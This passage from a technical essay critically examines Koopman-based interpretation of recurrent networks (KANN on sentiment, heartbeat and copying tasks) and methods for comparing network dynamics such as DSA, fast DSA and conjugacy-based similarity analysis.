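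### The "not bad" component

To study phrases, Naiman and Azencot collected 256 review sequences containing "not bad" or "not good" and looked at further components. The eighth component highlighted "not bad", "terribly wrong" and "quite ok". Naiman and Azencot conclude that such components track context.

An analyst could compare the eighth component's eigenvalue with 0.68 and 0.79, the approximate eigenvalues that correspond to the time constants Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found for modifiers. The conference paper does not give the eighth component's eigenvalue, but if it is close to 1, the component fades far too slowly to represent the effect of "not" on the next few words.

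The supplement extends the analysis to three-word phrases by inserting a word to make phrases such as "not extremely bad". When the components are ranked by projection magnitude, components 2 to 5 come first and highlight single words. Components 6 and 7 follow and highlight pairs, and components 9 and 10 highlight triples. Component 8, which highlighted pairs in the main text, is in none of these groups. A new batch gives a new C with its own numbering, so the two results don't conflict, but a number cannot identify a component from one fit to the next. There are up to 256 components to choose from and the only evidence is shaded text, so it would be surprising if none highlighted a given kind of phrase.

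The supplement also addresses the objection that linear dynamics should not be able to separate phrases that contain the same words in a different order, such as "not bad and very good" and "very bad and not good". Along the direction of greatest variance, the network's hidden state ends at 0.713 for the first phrase and −0.572 for the second. KANN's values are 0.598 and −0.237, which have the correct signs.

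However, KANN's values also follow the network's jumps at each word, although C never receives the words. The information about word order must have come from the true hidden states. The example shows that C preserves the distinction between the two phrases, but the nonlinear network made it.

### One line attractor or four slow components

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found a single line attractor, but Naiman and Azencot argue that the attracting surface has more dimensions and that KANN divides it into parts with separate meanings. They argue for a global method because KANN fits all the recorded states, both near fixed points and far from them.

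If the network responds differently in different regions, as it does just after "not", a single matrix fitted to all of them can only average over those responses. KANN's fit also covers only the states in its recordings.

Part of the disagreement comes from where each side sets the boundary between slow and fast components. In the Yelp network of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, the second and third slowest components had eigenvalues of about 0.990, right at KANN's threshold, so the network could have up to three slow components by KANN's criterion.

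Differences in architecture and data probably explain only part of the gap, because Maheswaranathan and colleagues got similar results with a GRU on IMDB, the combination that KANN analyses.

A more basic problem is that the number of slow eigenvalues need not equal the dimension of the attractor. Suppose a network's hidden state always has the form (1, s, s²), where the score s is multiplied by 0.9965 at each step. The states lie on a single curve, but a linear fit returns three slow eigenvalues: 1 for the constant, 0.9965 for s and 0.9930 for s². The eigenvalue for s² appears because products of eigenfunctions are also eigenfunctions, as noted earlier. The fixed points of the Yelp network lay near a curve, and KANN does not remove the constant, so a single curve could produce several of the four eigenvalues.

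In the preprint, Naiman and Azencot describe the structure of the sentiment network as "essentially 1D" and present evidence for this. In one analysis, the three leading directions held about 87%, 10% and 2.5% of the variance in the hidden states. Applying C once left the first direction almost unchanged in size (a factor of 1.005) and shrank the other two by factors of 0.784 and 0.846. They then classified reviews by the sign of a weighted sum of the final state's three coordinates, using the variance shares as weights. This method agreed with the network on 98% of 16,000 reviews and was slightly more accurate than the network (86.84% against 86.28%).

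The persistent tone of real reviews and the padding also remain possible explanations for an eigenvalue close to 1.

Disturbing the same GRU would settle the matter. While the network reads a real review, the analyst adds a small multiple of the pattern u_j, converted back to the original units, so that only component j changes. For the complex pair, she adds the real and imaginary parts in separate runs. She then compares each disturbed run with an undisturbed one 50 words after the disturbance.

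KANN's eigenvalues predict that about three quarters or more of every push to the hidden state will remain, and that the four leftover differences will point in four independent directions. If the network instead has a single line attractor, the differences should collapse onto one direction within a few words, because the state returns to the line wherever it started. The push has to be small and should be repeated at many points, since a curved line changes direction along its length.

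An analyst who has only recordings can use the refit suggested earlier, which is done on real words with the word vectors as a separate term, and add a constant. If only one slow eigenvalue remains, the case for four components is weak. If several remain, that rules out tone and padding as the main causes, but it doesn't prove there are four dimensions, because of the curve problem.

### Heartbeats

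Hidden states from the heartbeat task are harder to summarise with a few directions than those from the sentiment task. Naiman and Azencot report that three directions accounted for at least 95% of the variance in the sentiment networks. In one heartbeat network, five directions accounted for only 58.6%, and it took at least 17 to pass 90%.

In the conference paper, the encoder of the LSTM autoencoder reads a 140-value heartbeat from the ECG5000 dataset, and the decoder reconstructs the beat from the encoder's final hidden state. Naiman and Azencot trained the autoencoder only on normal beats so that abnormal ones would have larger reconstruction errors.

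To interpret a pair of components, they took the final hidden states of 64 normal test beats, kept only that pair's share, and passed the result to the decoder. They then compared the median decoded beat with the median original. Four pairs stood out:

- components 58 and 59 reproduced the minimum near step 3;
- components 25 and 26 reproduced the stretch from step 35 to step 75;
- components 9 and 10 reproduced the maximum at step 103;
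- components 50 and 51 roughly reproduced a smaller peak at step 133.

Naiman and Azencot chose these four parts of the beat by hand, looking for places where normal and abnormal beats differ. That is reasonable, but a median curve passes close to the original at some steps by chance. The result would be more convincing if they had fixed in advance both the salient points and the rule for matching them to pairs.

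The supplement compares KANN with principal components and their nonlinear version, kernel principal components. For each part of the beat, it gives the distance between the signal and each method's closest reconstruction.

| Part of the beat | Principal components | Kernel principal components | KANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 1.582 | 0.076 | 0.032 |
| Steps 35 to 75 | 1.220 | 1.105 | 0.511 |
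| Step 103 | 0.336 | 0.410 | 0.172 |
| Step 133 | 1.169 | 0.722 | 0.087 |

KANN outperforms the other methods in every comparison, and by a wide margin at step 133. But each KANN reconstruction uses a pair of components, while the other methods apparently use one direction at a time. A fair comparison would give every method the same number of directions.

A decoder trained on normal beats may also supply much of the shape by itself. In the preprint's heartbeat analysis, the decoder produced a representative beat even from a hidden state of all zeros, and most eigenvectors produced beats very similar to that one. A component that adds almost nothing could therefore seem to reproduce the maximum at step 103. To find the component's own contribution, the analyst should subtract the beat decoded from the zero state, and do the same with random pairs of directions.

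The printed formula for keeping only one pair's contribution also appears to contain an error. It takes the absolute value of every entry of V_ij U_ij, where V_ij is the pair's two columns of V and U_ij is its two rows of U, so negative entries become positive. The correct matrix is V_ij U_ij itself, which is already real for a conjugate pair.

The effect is easy to see in three units that pass their values round in a circle. The state (1, 1, 1) never changes, so it contains nothing of the rotating pair, and the correct matrix sends it to zero:

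```
         [  2/3  −1/3  −1/3 ]
V U  =   [ −1/3   2/3  −1/3 ]
         [ −1/3  −1/3   2/3 ]
```

With absolute values, the result is (4/3, 4/3, 4/3), larger than the original state. If the code follows the printed formula, the decoded heartbeats mix in other components and the four assignments above are unreliable.

### What the silhouette scores show

Naiman and Azencot also asked whether the hidden states separate normal from abnormal beats. They combined 64 beats of each kind and computed silhouette scores for the full hidden states, the first five principal components and the five dominant Koopman components. Silhouette scores are near 0 when states lie close to the boundary between the classes. The Koopman components had lower scores than the other two.

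They conclude that the network in effect learns one class. On their account, it represents all beats using the main features of normal ones, and abnormal beats can be distinguished only later, by their reconstruction error. This is consistent with the training, which used only normal beats.

The scores alone do not establish it, though. The full hidden states separated the classes better than the five chosen components did, so those components leave out part of the difference between normal and abnormal beats. Naiman and Azencot also say that the network reconstructs abnormal beats relatively well. Since the decoder works from the final hidden state, that state must contain a good deal of information about what makes those beats abnormal.

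The preprint's heartbeat analysis gives a rather different account. It ranks components by the size of their eigenvalues instead of by projection magnitude. The two dominant pairs, 0.994 ± 0.016i and 0.988 ± 0.057i, mostly described abnormal beats, and the preprint describes them as instrumental in detecting those beats. The two analyses used separately trained networks, so both accounts could be right, but an analyst who had seen only one would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

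### Copying digits

The copying network, which has to hold three digits through 30 blanks, has 48 units and reached 100% accuracy. Its recurrent matrix is orthogonal, and its fitted operator is close to orthogonal, with a relative squared error of 0.0625 between CᵀC and the identity matrix. The supplement reports that 44 of 47 eigenvalues have approximately unit length, and gives as an example a horizon of 418 steps at ε = 0.1, far more than the 30 the task requires.

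"Approximately" here means within 0.05, a range that includes eigenvalues with very different memory lengths. An eigenvalue of 0.95 has a horizon of only 45 steps at the same ε, and its component keeps about 21% of its size across the blanks.

The supplement attributes the near-orthogonality to the task. Copying preserves the distances between sequences, and the Koopman operator of an invertible, volume-preserving map is unitary, the complex counterpart of orthogonal. But this treats the source map as a map from whole input sequences to whole output sequences, whereas C maps one hidden state to the next. A simpler explanation is that the network's recurrent matrix is orthogonal by design.

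Results from networks without that design support the simpler explanation. Naiman and Azencot also trained a vanilla RNN, an LSTM and a GRU to copy digits, and all three had accuracy above 95%. The fitted operators for the vanilla RNN and the GRU had eigenvalues above 1. A GRU's hidden state is bounded, so such an eigenvalue can at most describe growth over part of the sequence.

When Naiman and Azencot multiplied a single eigenvector by different complex numbers and passed the real part to the readout, they obtained different digits. The sixth eigenvector, for example, gave 0, 5 or 7 depending on the complex number's angle. They interpret this to mean that the network divides its hidden-state space into regions, one for each digit, and moves the components to the right angles at the right time. A component therefore need not represent a single digit, so it would be a mistake to name it after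 the first digit it produces.

### Before naming a component

It is unclear whether independent researchers have repeated these analyses on recurrent networks. *Koopman-informed recurrent neural networks* (2024) estimates a Koopman matrix by extended dynamic mode decomposition and builds it into a new recurrent network, partly to make the network easier to interpret. It doesn't test KANN's readings of trained networks. The code from Naiman and Azencot covers the sentiment task, so a first replication would take little work.

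An analyst should begin by refitting C on other batches from the same network. The numbering of the components changes between batches, so she has to match them by their eigenvalues and patterns. Two components with nearly equal eigenvalues may also mix from one batch to the next. In that case only the plane they span is stable, and any label should apply to the plane rather than to either component.

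She should then retrain the network from different random starting weights. The hidden units of two networks don't correspond, so she cannot compare patterns directly, but she can run both networks on the same reviews and correlate the amounts a_j over time. The published evidence is mixed. The supplement reports similar leading eigenvalues for a vanilla RNN, an LSTM and a GRU on the sentiment task, but in the preprint the vanilla RNN has a completely different spectrum, with most eigenvalues having magnitude 1.

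Word highlighting needs random directions as a control. If three directions account for 87%, 10% and 2.5% of the variance, a direction that weights them equally has a correlation of about 0.93 with the first. Most random directions would therefore highlight much the same words as the dominant one. This may also be why eigenvectors from the Fourier basis highlighted sensible words despite a very poor fit. Naming a component after a kind of word is justified only if the component picks out those words better than random directions do, with neutral words included in the count.

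Finally, she should change the component and see whether the output changes. The obvious method, subtracting a_j u_j from the hidden state at every step as the network runs, can put the network in states it would otherwise never visit. In the two-unit example at the start of this section, removing the first component from (0, 1) leaves (−1, 1), which is longer than the original state. A change in the output might then come from the unusual state rather than from the missing component.

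It is safer to swap the component between reviews, replacing its value in a favourable review with its value from an unfavourable one at the same step and leaving everything else unchanged. If the component encodes the running verdict, the classification should move towards unfavourable, and it should move much less when the analyst swaps an equally large component in another direction.

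## Comparing the dynamics of two networks

Two networks trained on the same task from different random weights end up with different hidden units, and a unit in one may have no counterpart in the other. If hidden units are only measurements of an underlying dynamical system, two networks with very different hidden states may still follow the same dynamics, just as a Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer in the same cup of tea show different numbers but track the same cooling.

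A common way to compare hidden states is Procrustes analysis, which rotates one network's states as close as possible to the other's and measures the remaining gap. It compares the shapes the states trace out, but not the rules that lead from one state to the next.

### Conjugacy

Let f and g be the rules of two systems that receive no outside input. The systems are topologically conjugate if some relabelling h matches each state of one to exactly one state of the other, continuously in both directions, and satisfies

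h∘f = g∘h.

Here h without a subscript is the relabelling, not a hidden state. Taking a step and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then taking a step. Suppose the tea cools halfway to a room temperature of 20 °C every minute, so f(x) = 0.5x + 10. The relabelling is h(x) = 1.8x + 32, and the rule in Fahrenheit is g(y) = 0.5y + 34. From 80 °C, a step gives 50 °C, which is 122 °F. Converting first gives 176 °F, and a step from there also gives 122 °F.

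Conjugate systems have the same number of fixed points and the same number of cycles of each length, but their rates of convergence can differ. The rules x′ = 0.5x and y′ = 0.125y are conjugate through h(x) = x³, because (0.5x)³ = 0.125x³, yet at a threshold of 0.01 their memory horizons are 7 steps and 3 steps. If h and its inverse are both smooth, the eigenvalues at matching fixed points must agree. They can differ in this example because the inverse of x³ has infinite slope at 0. An analyst comparing the memory of two networks therefore needs smooth conjugacy.

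Two networks can have conjugate dynamics simply because they read the same input. If each network synchronises with the source through a one-to-one map, its settled dynamics are the source map in different coordinates. The two networks' settled dynamics are then conjugate to each other, no matter how much the networks' own memories differ.

### Dynamical similarity analysis

In 2023, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which compares fitted operators instead of hidden states.

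1. Record hidden states from both networks and join each state to several earlier ones, as in delay embedding.
2. For each network, keep the r leading directions of these long vectors and rescale them so that the data have the same size along each. This rescaling is called whitening.
3. Fit a matrix A to each network that carries the rescaled coordinates one step forward.
4. Find the orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that brings the two matrices closest:

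   d = min over Q of |A₁ − Q A₂ Qᵀ|,

   where |·| is the square root of the sum of squared entries. An alternative version reports an angle between 0 and π.

Whitening matters more than it may seem. Take the earlier two-unit network driven by a quarter-turn rotation, and a second network whose units settle to cos θ and sin θ. Their operators are

```
A₁ = [ −2    2 ]        A₂ = [ 0  −1 ]
     [ −2.5  2 ]             [ 1   0 ]
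```

Both matrices have eigenvalues i and −i, and the networks are conjugate. But without whitening, no orthogonal Q brings the distance below 3.35, more than twice the size of A₂ (1.41). After whitening over a full cycle, both matrices are quarter-turn rotations, and the distance is 0.

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on systems whose dynamics they already understood.

| Experiment | True relation | Delays | Rank | DSA result |
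|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 networks trained on a memory task | Same dynamics | 75 | 100 | Distances close to 0 |
| Three decision systems with the same average path | Different dynamics | 100 | 50 | Almost perfect classification |
| Ring attractor, smoothly deformed | Same dynamics | 10 | 1,000 | Angles of 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Ring attractor cut into a line | Different dynamics | 10 | 100 | Angle jumps from near 0 to almost π/2 |

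The memory task is the three-channel task that Smith and colleagues also used. Earlier work had found that networks solve it with eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of signals. The 240 networks had 50 units each and covered four architectures and two activation functions. A linear classifier could identify a network's architecture with high accuracy from Procrustes distances, but did little better than chance from DSA distances.

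A measure too insensitive to detect anything would also pass that test, so the measure must also be tested on the three decision systems described earlier, whose inputs force them onto the same average path.

A ring attractor is a network in which a bump of activity can sit anywhere on a circle, as in models of an animal's sense of direction. When Ostrow and colleagues squeezed the bump, which changes the ring's shape but not its dynamics, the DSA distance barely changed while the Procrustes distance grew. When they removed neurons to open the ring into a line, the DSA distance stayed small between lines of very different curvature and rose sharply only when the ring was nearly complete.

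They also treated training as a dynamical system, with one step per epoch, and used DSA to compare how the activations and weights of image classifiers changed. A linear classifier using the DSA distances was 88.5% accurate at identifying which of four learning rules had trained a network, and averaged 81% over a wide range of settings. An earlier method with a linear classifier had reached about 55%.

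### A faster version

A single DSA comparison took between 30 seconds and a few minutes on a V100 graphics processor. At one minute each, comparing all pairs of the 240 networks would take about 20 days. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025), co-written by two of DSA's inventors, speeds up the comparison in two ways.

The first chooses the rank automatically. A formula from random matrix theory uses the median singular value and the shape of the data matrix to set a cutoff, and the analyst discards every direction whose singular value falls below it. On a Lorenz system spread across 128 noisy measurements, the rule returned the correct rank of 3 at moderate noise levels. With very little noise, it tends to keep too many directions because the median reflects signal rather than noise. Trained artificial networks usually have no internal noise, so an analyst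 should check the chosen rank against prediction error.

The second is a faster search for Q. The original search restores exact orthogonality after every update. Behrad and colleagues tried three alternatives and recommend one called Landing, which lets Q become slightly non-orthogonal and repeatedly corrects it. In their results section, they report that the new methods were about 15 times as fast in both ring experiments, but in the discussion they give a figure of at least 150 times for the deformed ring, so the size of the gain is unclear. One of the three alternatives became slower than the original on large matrices.

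The accuracy test used pairs of matrices that differed only by a known rotation, so the true distance was always 0. Landing came within 0.001 of 0 more often than the original search, while the other two alternatives rarely came that close for matrices larger than 2 × 2. A positive DSA distance can therefore result from a failure of the search. The test matrices were unrepresentative because they were symmetric, and symmetric matrices have only real eigenvalues and cannot describe rotational dynamics. Comparing their sorted eigenvalues would also have given the exact distance without a search.

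### Why an orthogonal match is not conjugacy

Ostrow and colleagues present DSA as a measure of how far two systems are from being conjugate. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) argues that an orthogonal match between operators is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy.

Their argument starts from what a relabelling does to measurements. Let Φ be a list of observables for the system with rule f, and Ψ a list for the system with rule g. Suppose matrices F and G carry these lists one step forward, so that Φ(f(x)) = FΦ(x) and Ψ(g(y)) = GΨ(y). A relabelling h turns each observable of the second system into an observable of the first, and a matrix P records how: Ψ(h(x)) = PΦ(x). If h is a conjugacy, then

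GPΦ(x) = GΨ(h(x)) = Ψ(g(h(x))) = Ψ(h(f(x))) = PΦ(f(x)) = PFΦ(x),

and so PF = GP. The matrix that aligns the operators has to come from a relabelling, whereas DSA accepts any orthogonal matrix.

Two networks' operators can match even when neither network is a relabelling of the other. Relabelling preserves products, so if one observable is the square of another, it stays the square after relabelling. An orthogonal matrix need not preserve products. For example, suppose one network's units hold 1, s and s², where s is multiplied by 0.9 at each step. Another network's units hold 1, s and u, where u is a separate quantity that is multiplied by 0.81 at each step. Both operators are diagonal with entries 1, 0.9 and 0.81, so they match even though u is not the square of s.

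Suppose the starting values of s are symmetric around zero, and those of u are drawn independently from the distribution of s². DSA uses only averages of products of pairs of recorded numbers. With enough sequences, these averages agree for the two networks, so the DSA distance is 0 for any number of delays. But the states holding s² lie on a curve, while those holding u fill part of a plane, and no continuous relabelling turns a curve into part of a plane. Counting slow eigenvalues led to the same problem earlier.

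Godara and colleagues prove that two systems can have matching Koopman operators even when no relabelling turns one system into the other. Their proof uses the exact, infinite operators, so approximation error plays no part. In simplified form, their example compares endless sequences of coin flips with endless rolls of a three-sided die, each with a pointer that moves one place per step. In both systems, the Koopman operator leaves constants unchanged and shifts infinitely many uncorrelated patterns by one place, so an orthogonal change of coordinates (strictly, a unitary one) matches the operators exactly. But 2ⁿ coin sequences repeat every n steps, compared with 3ⁿ die sequences, and a relabelling would have to preserve that number.

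DSA may report a large distance between conjugate systems because P is orthogonal only under special conditions, mainly that the relabelling preserves the weight given to each region of states. For example, the relabelling h(x) = x + 0.1 sin(πx) on the interval from 0 to 1 stretches distances by 31% near 0 and shrinks them by 31% near 1. If the observables give equal weight to equal lengths, its P is not orthogonal.

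Whitening weakens this part of the objection. It weights states by how often the network visits them. If two networks' recordings correspond state by state, the relabelling preserves those weights, which is why whitening reduced the distance between the two rotation networks to 0. Whitening does not help when the networks differ in how often they visit matching states, or when the directions kept for each network carry different information.

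Behrad and colleagues built two nonlinear systems with the same eigenvalues but different eigenvectors. Fast DSA separated them, while a quicker method that compares only eigenvalues struggled. They count this as a success, but two linear systems with the same eigenvalues, none repeated, are always conjugate, whatever their eigenvectors. Sensitivity to eigenvectors is useful for describing how networks differ, but in a test of conjugacy it can make conjugate systems look different.

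The original DSA paper offers a partial remedy: searching over all invertible matrices when conjugacy is the only concern. This includes the non-orthogonal matrices that DSA misses, but also more matrices that no relabelling could produce. There appears to be no published reply to the objection from DSA's inventors.

### Searching only over relabellings

Godara and colleagues propose conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA). The analyst supplies a family of candidate relabellings h_θ, where θ is an adjustable parameter. For each candidate, she fits P_θ by least squares, so that P_θΦ(x) comes as close as possible to Ψ(h_θ(x)) at a set of sample states. The score is

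d = min over θ of |P_θF − GP_θ| / |P_θ|.

P_θ need not be square, so the two systems may have different numbers of observables.

The main tests used the logistic map, f_k(x) = kx(1 − x), at ten values of k from 2 (where the system settles to a point) to 4 (where it is chaotic). Godara and colleagues computed the distances between all pairs of these systems, then changed the description of one system in each pair and computed the distances again. Since this left the dynamics the same, the pattern of distances should not have changed.

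One test relabelled each state x as x + θ sin(πx). As θ rose to 0.30, the correlation between the DSA distances before and after relabelling fell below 0.5, while for CSA it stayed close to 1. CSA also recovered the value of θ. Another test left the states unchanged but described one side of the comparison with sines and cosines and the other with Legendre polynomials.

| Method | Correlation with original distances | Normalised error |
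|---|---|---|
| CSA | 0.977 | 0.212 |
| DSA | 0.671 | 0.741 |

These tests used fixed lists of observables, which is not how analysts normally run DSA. A third test used delay embedding, with 100 delays and rank 20, to compare a rule that contracts towards ½ with relabelled versions of it. CSA distances never exceeded about 0.08. DSA distances, divided by the square root of the rank, rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the relabelling grew stronger.

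Even this was not quite DSA as published, because the published formulas project onto the leading directions without whitening them. Whitening might not have fixed DSA, though, because two directions are enough to predict the contracting rule accurately, while its relabelled versions require more. The two fits therefore recover different parts of the same Koopman operator.

In all three tests, Godara and colleagues gave CSA an advantage by supplying a family that contained the true relabelling. In the delay-embedding test, CSA also used the known rules of both systems to compute observables at new states. Godara and colleagues acknowledge that they aimed to isolate the mathematical problem rather than offer a finished tool. They did not experimentally test the other half of the objection, that DSA can rate non-conjugate systems as similar.

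An analyst with two 256-unit networks has no such family available. If the family is too narrow, conjugate networks will look different, and if it is too flexible, it may fit chance patterns in a finite recording. Godara and colleagues suggest invertible neural networks as candidates but did not try them. There may be a shortcut for two synchronised networks reading the same text. Their hidden states at each step are already paired, so the analyst could fit P directly to these pairs and test whether PF = GP on other sequences. Even a good result would not show how much of the match comes from the shared text.

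### DSA on networks trained with pictures and symbols

In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) used DSA to test whether a network trained on symbols can process pictures in the same way as one trained on pictures. They trained 128-unit LSTMs to judge whether objects shown at different times matched. They then froze the recurrent weights of the symbol-trained networks, retrained the input and output layers on pictures, and compared the resulting hidden states with those of picture-trained networks.

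They used two delays and rank 3, and varied the number of principal components from 2 to 50. As a baseline, they measured the distances between picture-trained networks that differed only in their random seed, using six seeds and 12 tasks. With five or more components, the transplanted recurrent weights were no further from the picture-trained networks than those networks were from one another. Untrained recurrent weights were much further away.

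The comparisons with other seeds and with untrained weights make these distances much easier to interpret. Bai and colleagues also found that the signals entering the two kinds of recurrent layer remained quite different, so the input layer alone does not explain the match. But each trial lasted only six steps, and a rank-3 operator has at most three eigenvalues, so the analysis could have missed finer differences.

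### What a small or large distance shows

A small DSA distance shows that, after a rotation, much the same linear rule predicts both networks' recorded states. This result is informative only if the same settings give a clearly larger distance for networks that ought to differ, such as untrained ones. A small distance does not establish conjugacy, as the example of the networks holding s² and u shows. A shared input can also produce a small distance even when the networks' own memories differ. In that case, Huang and colleagues' version of DSA, which fits the inputs separately, is the better choice. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues point out that DSA also does not measure how noisy a system is. For example, a unit that halves its state at each step and adds random noise has a fitted multiplier of 0.5 whether the noise is large or small.

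A large distance can have several causes. To rule out a failed search, the analyst can compare a network with a copy whose hidden states have been rotated. The distance should be 0. Comparing two batches from the same network shows how much the distance depends on the sample. She should also vary the delays and the rank, and check that both operators predict new sequences well. If the distance stays large, the recorded dynamics differ by more than a rotation, but the networks may still be conjugate through a relabelling that DSA cannot represent.

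An analyst must find a difference that no relabelling can remove to show that two networks are not conjugate. With full access, she can hold the input constant and count fixed points and cycles. For example, at zero input the earlier one-bit network has three fixed points, while h_t = 0.5h_{t−1} + x_t has one. The earlier networks that count 1s modulo three and modulo six are also not conjugate, because their cycles differ in length.
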